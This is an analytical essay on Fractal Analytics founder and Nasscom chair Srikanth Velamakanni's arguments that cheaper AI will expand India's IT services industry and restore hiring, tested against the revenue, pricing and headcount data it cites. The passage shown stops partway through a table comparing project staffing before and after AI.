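# Srikanth Velamakanni on AI, jobs and India's IT services industry

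## Velamakanni, India's IT services model and his views up to 2025

Indian entrepreneur Srikanth Velamakanni co-founded Fractal Analytics in 2000 and is still its group chief executive. Fractal sells enterprise AI, meaning AI that large companies build into their operations and decisions. Since April 2026, he has also chaired Nasscom, the trade body of India's technology industry.

The industry Nasscom represents has nearly six million workers and annual revenue of about $315 billion, according to the forecast in MEA Tech Watch's *India’s IT Industry Set to Surpass $300 Billion* (2026). Much of its business is IT services, which means building, running and maintaining software and computer systems for client companies, usually under contract. Another part is business process management (BPM), or running a client's routine operations, such as call centres, claims or payroll. Generative AI,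 which writes text and program code on request, can do a growing share of both. Velamakanni nevertheless believes AI will enlarge the industry and hiring will recover. In 2023, however, the only fear about AI he admitted to was that there might not be enough jobs.

### Fractal and Nasscom

Velamakanni trained as an electrical engineer, took an MBA and worked briefly in investment banking. In 2000 he and five friends quit their jobs and put in 200,000 rupees each, about $2,400, to start Fractal, according to The Ken's *Fractal’s Srikanth Velamakanni on surviving before thriving*. They wanted to sell companies mathematical predictions of how customers would behave, which hardly anyone was buying then. Their first client was ICICI, an Indian bank. They built it a model to predict which borrowers would default, free of charge, in return for a recommendation if the model worked. *Srikanth Velamakanni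 on the inventor’s curse, becoming comfortable with criticism*, a podcast by the investment firm Blume Ventures, covers those years in detail.

Fractal later narrowed its target clients to businesses with at least $10 billion in revenue, $20 billion in market value or 30 million customers. It also gave up its home market. CEOInterviews.AI's profile *Srikanth Velamakanni* quotes him as saying, "India is a market we will not serve." According to 5paisa's *Fractal Analytics IPO Makes Flat Debut then Declines, Lists at ₹900* (2026), Fractal's clients now include Citibank, Costco, Mars, Nestlé and Philips, which use its systems to forecast supply chains, manage risk and tailor marketing to individual customers.

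Fractal went public in February 2026 with a share offering worth $314 million (Latham & Watkins, *Latham Advises Fractal Analytics on US$314 Million IPO*, 2026). The shares opened on the National Stock Exchange at 876 rupees, below the issue price of 900 (Business Today, 2026). Entrepreneur India's *Fractal IPO* (2026) put the price at more than a hundred times earnings, which reflects expectations of strong growth. Indian IT shares had plunged in the weeks before, according to the same article, and the weak sentiment affected Fractal even though it is an AI company.

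Velamakanni was Nasscom's vice-chair before its members made him chair. In Rediff's *Nasscom's New Chairman Outlines AI And Revenue Growth Strategy* (2026), he told the news agency PTI that his priorities were to restore revenue growth, raise revenue per employee and persuade companies to spend more on technology. Nasscom's announcement, in Analytics Insight's *Srikanth Velamakanni Appointed Chairperson of Nasscom; Kishor Patil elected as Vice Chairperson*, added preparing the workforce "to lead with AI" to these priorities.

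He therefore speaks both as a seller of enterprise AI and as the head of a lobby whose members sell work that AI can partly do. Optimism helps him sell AI and reassures the members' clients, investors and recruits. The two interests can also coincide on policy. In June 2025, as head of Fractal, he said that Indian companies spend only 2 to 3 per cent of revenue on technology and must double their investment, and ten months later higher technology spending was on Nasscom's agenda. These interests don't make him wrong, but they are a reason to test his arguments rather than rely on his position.

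### How Indian IT services firms earn money

Indian IT services firms have traditionally charged for their staff's time. Outlook Business' *AI Pushes IT Services to Outcome-Based Deals as Clients Demand Results* explains that under a "time and material" contract, the client pays based on the hours spent on a project and the number of staff involved. Bardia (2025), in *GenAI Recodes Indian IT Shift*, names Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services, two of the country's largest suppliers, among the firms that bill partly by headcount.

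Suppliers profit from the gap between the hourly rate they charge and the hourly wage they pay. An engineer in Bengaluru earns far less than one in New York or London, so a supplier can charge well above its wage bill and still cost the client less than staff at home would. Ajit Deshmukh of the Indian financial group Equirus, writing in August 2025, described the industry's foundations as "labour arbitrage and contract coding". Firms widen the gap by hiring large numbers of freshers, the Indian term for newly graduated recruits, at low pay and setting a much smaller number of experienced people over them. Rafee Tarafdar, the chief technology officer of Infosys, expected this "pyramid" to change, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI reshapes India’s tech workforce, says Infosys tech chief* (2025).

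Firms increased their revenue by selling more hours of work, which required hiring more people. C. Vijayakumar, chief executive of the IT services firm HCLTech, told Business Standard in February 2025 that there had been "a lot of linearity in revenue growth for the last 30 years" and that this should now start to change.

The consultancy Zinnov points out that when AI tools shorten a job, the supplier delivers sooner, bills fewer hours and earns less. This is usually called compression, meaning a fall in the hours or revenue for a given piece of work because AI does part of it.

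An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that ten engineers each spend 2,000 hours a year on one client's software. The supplier bills $30 an hour, and each hour costs it $18 in wages and overheads. AI tools then allow five engineers to do the same work. (The example leaves out the price of the tools.)

| Invented contract | Engineers | Hours | Revenue | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
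| Hourly billing, before AI | 10 | 20,000 | $600,000 | $360,000 | $240,000 |
| Hourly billing, hours halved | 5 | 10,000 | $300,000 | $180,000 | $120,000 |
| Outcome-based price, hours halved | 5 | 10,000 | $600,000 | $180,000 | $420,000 |

Outcome-based pricing means charging for a result instead of for hours worked. If a client has agreed to pay $600,000 for working software, the supplier still earns that amount when its costs fall, and it keeps the saving as profit.

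The supplier is unlikely to keep all of that profit. A client who knows that the job now takes half the effort will want a discount at renewal, and at a price of $400,000 the supplier would make $220,000, slightly less than before AI. The supplier also carries the risk of overruns. If the job grew to 24,000 hours, hourly billing would bring in $720,000, but the agreed price of $600,000 would leave a profit of only $168,000. HCLTech's management argues in *AI will reshape IT services, but margins and growth can improve* that margins are more likely to expand than shrink under such contracts if suppliers manage this risk well. HCLTech has an interest in this forecast because it is one of those suppliers.

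As the column counting engineers shows, five of the ten lose their place on the contract under either kind of pricing. A firm that changes its pricing may preserve its revenue, but those five keep their jobs only if it finds other work for them. So claims that the industry will grow and that it will hire need separate evidence.

Velamakanni illustrates the value of speed with a story from Fractal's earlier years. A large client moved a project from Fractal to another vendor, then moved it back three or four years later. The client had found that Fractal was much more expensive but did in three weeks what the other firm did in three months. If both firms had charged the same hourly rate, Fractal would have earned about a quarter as much for the same result.

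Velamakanni told the podcast host Alejandro Cremades in 2023 that clients paid Fractal for outcomes, but also for setting up teams and working on projects. The company's revenue also grew roughly in line with its headcount. Around the end of 2022, Pai put Fractal at about 4,000 people, with revenue running at 20.4 billion rupees a year. *We see Agentic AI as a Once-in-a-Lifetime Opportunity* (Baruah, 2025) gives more than 5,000 people and revenue of 27.6 billion rupees for FY25, the Indian financial year to March 2025. Revenue rose by 36 per cent and staff by at least 25 per cent, so revenue per employee rose by some 8 per cent at most, before inflation. These figures are rounded, and a running rate is not quite comparable with a year's accounts, but they suggest that Fractal grew mostly by hiring, even though it sold AI.

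### What he said about AI and jobs, 2023 to 2025

Velamakanni made his clearest early statement on jobs in the 2023 conversation with Cremades, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Cremades asked him to imagine waking up in a world where Fractal had achieved everything it set out to do. Velamakanni described a place where machines handle the dull tasks, shopping is effortless, supply chains waste nothing and new products succeed. He added, unprompted, that his "only fear" was that in such a utopia "we may not have enough jobs for everybody", meaning the seven or eight billion people on the planet.

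He returned to the subject a few minutes later, when the host asked where AI was heading. He said AI might destabilise the world economy if companies adopted it hastily and without responsible practices, through its effects on jobs, competitiveness and "labor versus capital", meaning how income is divided between workers and owners. He still thought AI was a force for good overall.

Velamakanni was talking about the whole world in a distant, hypothetical future, and he did not mention Indian IT services or freshers, or give any dates. But he raised the worry himself, twice, and did not offer the usual reassurance that new kinds of work would replace the old.

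His other comments on AI in that interview were about technology and business. He called 2022 to 2023 the most significant year for AI in his memory, citing ChatGPT's ability to draw knowledge out of data and reason with it, and Google DeepMind's release of predicted structures for 200 million proteins. He expected AI assistants to support all decision-making before long. That is a forecast of demand for what Fractal sells, and it does not cover how many people companies would need once they had the assistants.

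There is little record of Velamakanni's views on jobs from 2024. Pratima H's *There is a price to be paid to be the first* (2024) introduces an interview on Fractal's path from data analysis to generative AI. The Economic Times' *Corner Office Conversation with Srikanth Velamakanni, Co-Founder, Fractal* (August 2024) covers the company's leadership crisis and whether AI would be "responsible or regulated". Lystn's *How to Build a $15 Billion Revenue Company*, from 2024 or later, covers the difficulty large companies have in moving AI beyond small trials. This gap is not evidence of his views on employment, because interviewers choose their subjects and the founder of a company preparing to sell shares could expect questions about the company.

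By June 2025 his theme was agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a task of many steps on their own rather than answer one question at a time. He told Baruah that Fractal saw in it "a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity to reimagine every business process with AI", and gave marketing, customer service, trade finance and healthcare as examples. Fractal was planning Cogentiq, a platform of AI agents for corporate clients, and developing Project Pioneer, a group of cooperating agents for uses such as software development. He was describing Fractal's business and made no forecast about employment. But customer service is a staple of Indian BPM and software development is the core of IT services, so some of the processes Fractal hoped to reimagine were ones that other Indian firms employed thousands of people to carry out.

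Velamakanni asked about jobs directly in a conversation with Aamod Sathe, a director of data science at Meta, which Fractal published in its own magazine. *Racing ahead with AI* is undated but discusses events from the middle of 2025. Velamakanni asked whether an engineer could call up a ready-made model and bypass the data scientist altogether. He said AI agents could already enter contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build predictive models, and do everything from downloading the data to submitting the entry, and he asked how that affected careers in data science. Would there be enough jobs in five years, he asked, "or will AI shrink opportunities?"

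The optimistic replies came from Sathe, who rated data science among the best careers for the next three to five years. He expected agents to raise productivity tenfold and take over grunt work, such as cleaning data and building first versions of models, while people still worked out which problem needed solving. Velamakanni accepted this division of labour, saying that once someone has listened to the users and framed the problem, the rest "can be heavily automated".

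Sathe said that scale and complexity would grow, but he did not say by how much, and Velamakanni did not ask. The amount matters because if each data scientist gets through ten times as much, the existing work needs a tenth of the people, and the number of jobs holds up only if employers want about ten times as much work.

Velamakanni himself contributed a view of careers that he calls the "serial expert" model. He argued that people now spend five to ten years in a field before reinventing themselves, rather than forty years on one skill, and that AI may cut that cycle to two or three years. In his view, the skill that lasts is the ability to learn a new subject in depth within six to twelve months, create value in it for a few years and move on.

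If learning a field takes six months to a year, and the expertise then lasts two or three years, people will spend between a seventh and a third of their working lives retraining. Velamakanni did not say who would pay for that time. A firm that bills by the hour earns nothing from an employee who is training, and a fresher has no earlier expertise to earn a living from in the meantime.

The model is sensible enough as advice to an individual, and Sathe called it essential. It does not affect how many jobs there will be, since a workforce of fast learners can still outnumber the open positions. The number of jobs depends on how much work clients order, and Velamakanni argued in 2026 that cheaper technology makes them order more.

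## The argument that cheaper technology will create more work

Velamakanni made this argument in two interviews within days of becoming Nasscom's chair. In the first, NDTV Profit's *100x Growth Possible Despite AI Deflationary Pressures* (2026), the presenter asked about signs in company results that AI was starting to reduce revenue. Velamakanni answered that technology "has always been deflationary", meaning it gets cheaper over time, and that this does no harm because demand "always expands faster". He said the industry's growth depends on the balance between expansion, the new work that clients order because AI has made it cheaper or necessary, and compression. He admitted that the balance was then producing "somewhat muted growth" but called an improvement "a matter of time".

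A second presenter, Nidhi Raj, asked whether fewer billable hours would lead suppliers to undercut one another until revenue, exports and staff all shrank. Velamakanni replied that the world "needs thousand times more technology than it currently has", while AI brings "a 10x compression", so a hundredfold expansion is "still possible".

He repeated the sum to PTI two days later, in The Week's *AI to accelerate India's tech industry not a threat*. He conceded that AI makes it easier "to do the same work with fewer human hours", but concluded that "as growth restores, employment will also start to pick up."

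### The arithmetic

Velamakanni's example is a job that used to take 100 hours and now takes 10. If clients once ordered one such job and now order a thousand, the work takes 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 hours, a hundred times as many as before, so his arithmetic is correct. If suppliers still charge the same hourly rate, their revenue also rises a hundredfold.

In general, if the amount of work ordered grows by a factor of D and the hours for each job fall by a factor of C, total hours change by a factor of D/C. They rise only when D is larger than C.

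| Growth in work ordered (D) | Cut in hours per job (C) | Total hours, if 100 before |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

In the third case, clients order five times as much technology, but the work still needs only half the hours. The last case shows that C can also grow. If AI keeps improving until a 100-hour job takes six minutes, even a thousandfold increase in orders would only keep total hours the same.

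Whether D exceeds C depends largely on how buyers respond to lower prices, which economists measure by the price elasticity of demand. In the simplest model, when the price is divided by C, the amount bought is multiplied by C raised to the power of the elasticity. If a tenfold price cut brings a thousandfold rise in orders, the elasticity is 3, because 10³ = 1,000. At an elasticity of 1, orders grow tenfold and hours stay the same. The losing case in the table, with five times the orders, corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.7.

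Velamakanni's thousandfold figure is far more than he needs. An elasticity of 1.5 would multiply orders by about 32 and hours by about three, which would already be an enormous expansion. The English economist William Stanley Jevons described a similar effect in 1865, when he observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. But "always" is too strong, since customers won't phone their bank ten times as often just because answering a call costs a tenth as much.

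This calculation assumes that prices fall in step with hours and that price alone drives demand. New laws or security threats can make clients order work at almost any price, which would support Velamakanni's argument. Suppliers can also keep part of the saving, which weakens the link between revenue growth and jobs. If the hours needed for each project fall by 90% but the price only halves, clients order eight times as much work even at an elasticity of 3. Revenue then quadruples, while total hours fall by a fifth.

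That second possibility is close to what Velamakanni recommends. In the same NDTV Profit interview, he said that companies able to price "on an output or outcome basis" could increase both revenue and margins. Margins widen when prices fall more slowly than costs, but in his argument the extra orders come from falling prices, so clients have less reason to order more when a supplier keeps more of the saving.

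### From need to paid hours

As evidence of the thousandfold need, Velamakanni said that the software companies use is "extraordinarily clunky", and most office workers would agree. He added that nobody needs to be an economist to see this. But clunky software survives partly for economic reasons, because its owners have judged that replacing it costs more than it is worth. Some will change their minds when the price drops. The argument depends on how many, and he gave no estimate.

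He gave no date either. Nasscom's *India's tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026) put the industry's revenue at $315 billion in FY26, up 6.1 per cent. A hundred times that is $31.5 trillion, roughly the annual output of the United States. At 6.1 per cent a year, the industry would take about 78 years to reach that, so almost nothing that happens during his term as chair could disprove the claim that it is "still possible".

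Nasscom has published a much smaller forecast, for 2030. In June 2026, the news agency IANS reported in *AI to Boost India's IT Sector, Says Nasscom* (2026) that agentic AI could by then add $300–400 billion to the spending that technology services firms worldwide can compete for. If Indian firms won all of that spending, their industry would roughly double in size.

Even if clients spend more on technology, the money may not reach the firms Nasscom represents. The brokerage Kotak found in April 2026 that technology spending was accelerating but that the additional money was going into chips, AI models and software. The Tribune's *IT services growth to stay range bound at 3 per cent* describes the result as a smaller pie for Indian vendors. A few days earlier, Velamakanni had acknowledged that money was being diverted into data centres and chips. He expects this to be temporary, with spending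 on services to follow once the infrastructure is in place. That is plausible, since somebody has to connect the models to company systems, but how much clients will pay for this work is still unknown.

The remaining hours may not be worked by people. CEOInterviews.AI's profile *Srikanth Velamakanni* quotes him as saying that AI can finish a task that takes a person 16 hours of meticulous work in an hour or half an hour, and do it better. On those figures C is between 16 and 32, and most of the remaining time is machine time. The profile also quotes him as saying that AI "will replace that human time" wherever it is significantly cheaper and more accurate, and that the cost of human time will rise while the cost of AI falls. If so, new orders are as open to automation as old ones. The D/C formula therefore gives an upper limit on the hours for suppliers' staff, before subtracting the work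 that AI systems or the clients' own employees take over. If orders grow twentyfold and hours per job fall tenfold, total hours double, but if clients then do half of the work themselves, the suppliers' hours return to their original level.

### Old software and cheap data

Velamakanni's best example of work that customers would buy at a lower price is modernisation, the replacement or upgrading of outdated software and systems. Banks, insurers and governments run critical processes on programs in Cobol, a language that dates from 1959. Shrikanth G (2026), in *Nasscom 2026 Leadership Summit*, quotes Velamakanni, then Nasscom's vice-chair, as telling its leadership forum in February 2026 that there are 800 billion lines of Cobol in use and that "even $2 a line" makes a $1.6 trillion opportunity for technology services.

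The multiplication is right, but the $2 a line is an illustrative price. The total is also a one-time sum, because clients pay to modernise old code only once. Spread over ten years, it would come to $160 billion a year for all the world's suppliers together. If AI cuts the cost to 20 cents a line, the whole job is worth $160 billion in total.

The reasoning behind the number is stronger than the number itself. Companies have put off replacing these systems because the projects are expensive and a failure could stop payments or end careers. Velamakanni argued that AI lowers the cost and the uncertainty, so boards will approve projects they have postponed for years. Each project that would not otherwise have happened adds work, even if it takes few hours.

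Those hours may still be fewer than suppliers hope. Also in February, the AI company Anthropic announced that its programming tool Claude Code could help modernise Cobol systems in "quarters instead of years", and IBM's shares fell 13.2 per cent in a day. Shrikanth G, in *COBOL's AI moment*, points out that the tool targets the most labour-intensive part of such projects: exploring, analysing, documenting and restructuring the old code. Suppliers can still charge for proving that the new system behaves exactly as the old one did, for audit trails and for a safe switchover. Banks will pay well for this skilled work, but it won't require the large teams that Cobol projects used to employ.

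In a November 2026 letter to Fractal's shareholders, Velamakanni again argued for cheaper AI, comparing it with mobile data in India (Ruchica S, 2026, *Why Is Fractal's Founder Betting on Cheaper AI?*). When data became cheap, people used far more of it, and other businesses grew around it. He expects companies to apply AI in the same way to decisions that were previously too expensive to automate.

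The comparison works well for demand but is less helpful for employment, because a phone network can carry many times more data without a matching increase in staff. The businesses that developed around cheap data are the better parallel for what Fractal wants to become. Ruchica S has a similar reservation about revenue, noting that one cannot tell from falling model prices alone how much customers will spend on putting AI to use or which firms will win the work.

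Velamakanni also compares AI to the electrification of factories, an analogy he takes from the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb. Owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little until they rearranged the machines and the work. He believes companies are now at the first stage, having bought capable AI while much of their pricing, planning and customer service still runs as it did four years ago. Expansion might therefore lag behind compression, because a supplier can use AI to shorten an existing job at once, whereas a client needs time to redesign a business. Clients might buy help with that redesign, but the analogy doesn't show whether they would buy it from an Indian supplier or reorganise themselves.

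The letter accompanied Fractal's results for the September quarter. Revenue rose 20 per cent to 9.57 billion rupees, passing $100 million for the first time, and net profit rose 139 per cent to 792 million rupees. Large companies are evidently paying for enterprise AI.

Fractal also grew by 20 per cent in the previous quarter, but Velamakanni said in NDTV Profit's *Can Fractal Analytics Return To 30% Growth?* (2026) that he would be happy with more than 30 per cent. Revenue from technology, media and telecom clients had fallen by 22 per cent, while revenue from all others had grown by 35 per cent. (These figures imply that technology, media and telecom clients had supplied about a quarter of Fractal's revenue a year earlier.) For the same quarter, the Reuters journalists Suresh and Rajeswaran reported that analysts expected growth of around 14 per cent from India's six largest IT firms. Both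 growth rates are in rupees, so a weaker rupee raises them even if clients pay the same amount in dollars. Fractal was growing only somewhat faster than the largest firms. Its annual revenue of some $400 million is also little more than a thousandth of the industry's, so its success could continue for years without making up for a decline elsewhere.

### The shrinking pool and the expanding pool

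In an undated quotation in *Srikanth Velamakanni*, Velamakanni divides the revenue of Indian IT services firms into "a shrinking pool" and "an expanding pool". The shrinking pool comes from work the firms have done for 20 or 25 years: application maintenance (keeping existing software running), infrastructure management (servers and networks) and BPM.

Nasscom drew a similar distinction in a November 2026 report, *AI will reshape, not replace, IT services and BPM businesses in India*. According to Times of Oman's *AI may shrink traditional IT maintenance, call centre markets* (2026), the dividing line is whether AI mainly automates tasks clients already pay for, or makes new uses affordable and creates new requirements.

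| Line of work | Nasscom's assessment |
|---|---|
| Application maintenance | Shrinking, as AI takes over routine code analysis and testing |
| Infrastructure management | Less routine work, but new work in customised AI infrastructure and monitoring |
| Call centres | Under pressure, as customers serve themselves through AI |
| Modernisation | Growing, as upgrades take less time and money |
| Software for small and medium-sized businesses | Growing, as development costs fall |
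| Cybersecurity and AI governance | Growing, as companies need specialists to run AI safely |

This version of the growth argument is more useful than the thousandfold one because it is specific about where lower prices might increase demand. A small manufacturer that could never afford custom software may buy it at a fifth of the old cost, but a large bank already has its applications maintained and will mostly keep the savings. Since Velamakanni chairs Nasscom, his agreement with it is not independent confirmation. But a trade body has little to gain from telling its members that several of their main businesses are shrinking, which makes that half of the assessment more credible.

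The industry's revenue did not yet show the split clearly in FY26. India Business & Trade's *Beyond code* cites Nasscom estimates that BPM grew about 7 per cent, from $55 billion to $59 billion, while IT services grew about 4 per cent, from $143 billion to $149 billion. BPM, which Velamakanni puts in the shrinking pool, therefore grew faster than IT services, which contains most of the modernisation work. BPM covers much more than call centres, and long contracts can delay the effect of lower prices. Still, "shrinking" was a forecast for BPM as a whole, since its revenue was growing.

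AI services were still a small part of the industry. Nasscom put their revenue at $10–12 billion in FY26, under 4 per cent of the industry's total, though some companies do not disclose theirs. Kotak's base case, reported in The Tribune, was that AI would lower IT services prices by 3.5 per cent, with the cuts appearing first when large multi-year contracts came up for renewal. On revenue of $149 billion, that is a loss of about $5.2 billion. AI revenue would have to grow by nearly half to make up for one such cut, assuming that none of it merely replaced older work. That is achievable for a young business, but both changes are far smaller than a tenfold compression and a thousandfold expansion.

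Nasscom's November report is less encouraging about employment, stating that "growth in revenue or scope is decoupling from increase in headcount." Velamakanni had told PTI in April that employment would pick up as growth returned. Both can be true if growth is strong enough, but each percentage point of revenue growth will then add fewer jobs than it used to.

### When growth might return

In Rediff's *Nasscom To Focus On AI Integration And Revenue Growth* (23 April 2026), Velamakanni made a more modest forecast of "some restoration of revenue growth" as the year progressed. This was more hopeful than a report that Nasscom had published with the consultancy McKinsey eight months earlier. According to IANS's *AI to unlock $500 billion opportunity for India's tech services*, that report predicted muted growth in the near term and a stronger recovery between 2027 and 2030.

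Other forecasters were more pessimistic from the start. Six days after Velamakanni's interview, Kotak forecast no meaningful recovery in FY27. In June Accenture, a global consulting and IT services company that competes with the Indian firms, cut its growth forecast for its 2026 financial year from 4–5 per cent to 3–4 per cent, and Kotak again saw no imminent recovery, according to *Accenture Cuts Guidance, IT Sector Recovery Remains Elusive* (2026). Phil Fersht, head of the analyst firm HFS Research, held a view closer to Velamakanni's. In the firm's *AI market correction may create bigger opportunity for Indian IT firms* (2026), he expected six to nine more months of soft growth but a good long-term outlook, with revenue and margins following a "J-curve" in which they dip before they rise.

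Growth had not recovered by autumn. Business Standard's *India's IT companies likely to see sombre H1 FY27 as weakness persists* (2026) attributed the weak first half of the financial year to economic uncertainty, geopolitical turmoil and AI's pressure on prices. In November, a Nasscom report said IT services and BPM had entered a "reset" of 12 to 18 months, with moderate growth while firms changed what they sell. Clients were taking some operations back in-house, and AI was eroding the advantage of cheap labour. If counted from the report's publication, the reset would end between November 2027 and May 2028, well after the year in which Velamakanni had expected growth to start returning.

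That miss does not refute the larger argument. He had warned PTI that geopolitical uncertainty makes clients delay decisions, and a year with a conflict in the Middle East is a poor test of how demand responds to cheaper technology. An upturn could also still come later. Business Standard's *Accenture bets on AI, targets mid-single-digit growth for next two years* (2026) reports that Accenture expects faster growth only from its 2029 financial year, which begins in September 2028.

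The brokerage CLSA gives the argument some outside support, but on a longer timetable. It calculated in August 2026 that additional work from AI could outweigh the revenue lost to automation by FY30, according to webindia123's *AI volumes may outweigh revenue deflation for IT sector by FY30* (2026). If CLSA is right, Velamakanni will have been correct about the direction of revenue, but the increase will be nowhere near a hundredfold and will come about four years after the graduates of 2026 were looking for their first jobs.

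## The hiring slowdown and the case for fewer, better-qualified workers

In April 2026 Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) was planning to hire about 25,000 freshers in FY27, 43 per cent fewer than the 44,000 it hired the year before. The other large firms had either shrunk or planned only limited hiring, according to PTI's article in The Week. Velamakanni acknowledged to PTI that the pace of hiring had fallen and called it "the elephant in the room".

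He also pointed out that TCS's headcount had grown in its latest quarter. That is weak evidence about the hiring of freshers, because a firm can grow by recruiting experienced people from competitors. A firm can also hire thousands of graduates and still shrink if more people leave.

### Who is still hiring

Nasscom's estimates for FY26 look healthier than the TCS plan. While revenue rose 6.1 per cent to $315 billion, the workforce grew 2.3 per cent, from 5.82 million to 5.95 million, according to Outlook Business. That is a net gain of about 135,000 jobs, compared with 133,000 the year before.

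PTI's April article gives lower revenue figures for the industry, about $282 billion in FY25 and nearly $300 billion in FY26. These match the older estimates in Nasscom's *The Tech Industry in India likely to reach milestone $300Bn Revenue* (2025). In February 2026 Nasscom raised its FY25 figure to $297 billion. The revision increases the industry's estimated size but hardly changes its growth rate.

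Kelkar (2026), in *IT industry likely to hire 135,000 employees in FY26, projects Nasscom*, reports that a large part of the new jobs came from global capability centres, the offices that multinational companies run in India to do their own software, research and back-office work. These centres recruit people with skills similar to those of workers at IT services suppliers, but they are not suppliers themselves, and some do work that the parent company would otherwise have bought from one. Nasscom officials also told Kelkar that campus hiring had come down significantly.

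Headcount growth at the suppliers themselves has been much weaker. In Deccan Chronicle's *Mass Hiring in the IT Sector a Thing of Past* (2026), Aditya Jhaver, a director at the Indian ratings agency Crisil, put net additions at around 96,000 people in FY23 and virtually none over the last two years. Before that, headcount grew by 6–8 per cent a year. His figures and Nasscom's can both be right if nearly all of the 135,000 jobs were created outside the IT services firms. Velamakanni was therefore right to tell NDTV Profit that the industry was still adding employees, but headcount had stopped growing at the companies that used to recruit graduates in the tens of thousands.

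Crisil expects revenue growth and hiring in India's IT services industry to remain muted in both FY27 and FY28. Its July outlook, reported in Deccan Chronicle's *IT Services Revenue Growth and Net Headcount Addition To Remain Muted*, covers the 26 largest firms, which earn 55 per cent of the industry's revenue by Crisil's estimate. The Tribune's *Indian IT services growth to stay muted at 1-3% amid AI disruption* puts the forecast for FY27 revenue growth at 1-3 per cent.

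Brickwork, another ratings agency, predicted 6 per cent growth for the same year, according to Prokerala's *Indian IT sector's revenue growth to remain stable at 6 pc* (2026). Brickwork's figure for FY26 is the same 6.1 per cent that Nasscom gives for the whole industry, so its forecast probably covers more than the suppliers, and the two agencies disagree less than it seems. Brickwork also noted that the largest firms had begun FY27 with low single-digit growth, excluding currency effects.

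Even if revenue grows as Brickwork forecasts, hiring would not return to its old pace. Based on Nasscom's totals, revenue per employee rose 3.7 per cent in FY26, from about $51,000 to $52,900. If it rises by the same percentage again, headcount will grow only if revenue grows by more than 3.7 per cent.

| Revenue growth | Change in headcount if revenue per employee rises 3.7% |
|---|---|
| 1% (Crisil, low end) | −2.6% |
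| 3% (Crisil, high end) | −0.7% |
| 6% (Brickwork) | +2.2% |
| 10% | +6.0% |
| 12% | +8.0% |

The first two rows are rough, since they apply an industry-wide ratio to the suppliers alone, and Crisil itself expects the suppliers' headcount to be flat or slightly up. The last two rows show that revenue would have to grow by 10–12 per cent for headcount to grow by 6–8 per cent a year again. If revenue grew at Brickwork's 6 per cent, the industry would add around 130,000 jobs, about as many as in each of the last two years.

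### His explanations

Velamakanni told PTI that hiring had slowed because growth had been lower than expected and because AI had made it possible to do the same work in fewer hours. Two days earlier, he had told NDTV Profit that companies were putting their technology budgets into chips and data centres, partly "at the expense of employee growth". He said fresh graduates had suffered most all over the world.

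There is good evidence that growth has been slow. According to Jhaver, IT services revenue has grown by less than 5 per cent a year since FY24 because clients in the United States and Europe, who provide nearly 85 per cent of it, have tightened their budgets. The timing also suggests that AI did not start the slowdown. FY24 began in April 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, when IT services firms had barely begun to use such tools.

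Slow growth explains only part of the hiring slowdown. If employment had kept pace with revenue in FY26, the industry would have added about 355,000 jobs instead of 135,000. Nasscom's president, Rajesh Nambiar, called this gap between revenue growth and job growth "non-linearity", according to The Pioneer's *India FY26 tech revenues grow 6.1%, says Nasscom*. AI is one likely cause of the 220,000-job difference, but higher prices, a shift to better-paid work and fewer idle staff between projects would also make revenue grow faster than employment.

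Contracts offer more direct evidence of compression. Jhaver says that clients ask for the same results with fewer people, and that five or six employees with AI tools may now do work that once took ten. The Japanese bank Nomura expects AI-led price cuts to take 3–4 per cent off Indian IT firms' revenue in FY27, according to webindia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026). Jhaver's ratio is a rule of thumb and Nomura's figure is a forecast, but both support what Velamakanni said. Nomura also thinks price pressure could start to ease within two or three quarters, which would help revenue before it helped hiring.

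The shift of spending into chips and data centres, which Kotak also observed, is best seen as one reason for the slow growth. Of the causes Velamakanni gives, it is the easiest to reverse, which matters for the forecast. Clients can spend on services again once their data centres are built, but they won't go back to full teams after learning to do a job with half the people.

Velamakanni's forecast depends on which of these causes dominates. He told NDTV Profit that the fall in entry-level hiring was "a structural change", but also that it would resolve itself in the next couple of years, with employment growth returning to "some levels of normalcy". These statements are hard to reconcile, because "structural" usually describes a change that isn't expected to reverse by itself. Jhaver uses the word in that sense when he calls the fresher slowdown structural, and he thinks hiring won't return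 to its earlier levels even if revenue growth reaches double digits.

Employment depends on how quickly firms adopt AI tools as well as on how good the tools are. If five or six people can do the work of ten, as in Jhaver's ratio, each produces 67–100 per cent more. If that gain takes five years, productivity rises by 11–15 per cent a year, and at constant prices revenue would have to grow just as fast to keep the same number of people employed. If it takes ten years, revenue would have to grow by only 5–7 per cent a year.

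Velamakanni did not say what normal employment growth would be. If he meant 2 or 3 per cent a year across the whole industry, employment was already growing at that rate when he spoke. If he meant the suppliers' old 6–8 per cent, Crisil does not expect a return to that rate for several years.

### Talent density

In his first days as chair, Velamakanni was mainly reassuring about people. He told PTI on 23 April that machines would surpass human work without making human roles less important, and that "both can be true at the same time", as Rediff reported. Both can be true, but a role can stay important while employing fewer people. Airline pilots, for example, matter as much as ever, but airliners that once flew with a cockpit crew of five now fly with two.

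In the same interview, he predicted that companies would increase their revenue per employee. This is a sensible aim for a business that has depended on cheap labour, and staff who produce more can be paid more. But for any given revenue, more revenue per employee means fewer employees. *Srikanth Velamakanni* includes a stronger, undated prediction that AI will replace human time wherever it is cheaper and more accurate.

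By October 2026 he was putting this more bluntly, telling The Core Report, an Indian business programme, that the industry was moving from workforce size towards talent density, meaning the share of workers who are highly capable. The profile quotes him as saying that "we need fewer but much more qualified people". He reasoned that a very good developer with AI can build ten or a hundred times as much as five years ago.

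Whether this contradicts his April promise of continued hiring depends on what "fewer" refers to. If he meant fewer people per project, the two statements are consistent, because enough new projects could still raise the total. If the world needs a thousand times more technology, as he claims, there would be ten times as many jobs even if each developer became a hundred times more productive. If he meant fewer people in the whole industry, he had abandoned the promise. The first reading fits better with his other statements, but it makes continued hiring depend entirely on growth in demand that had not yet appeared.

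The April and October views also have different implications for graduates, even if total employment recovers. Suppose a project that used to take two experienced engineers and eight freshers now takes two of each with AI.

| | Experienced engineers | Freshers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 projects before AI | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| 10 projects with AI | 20 | 20 | 40 |
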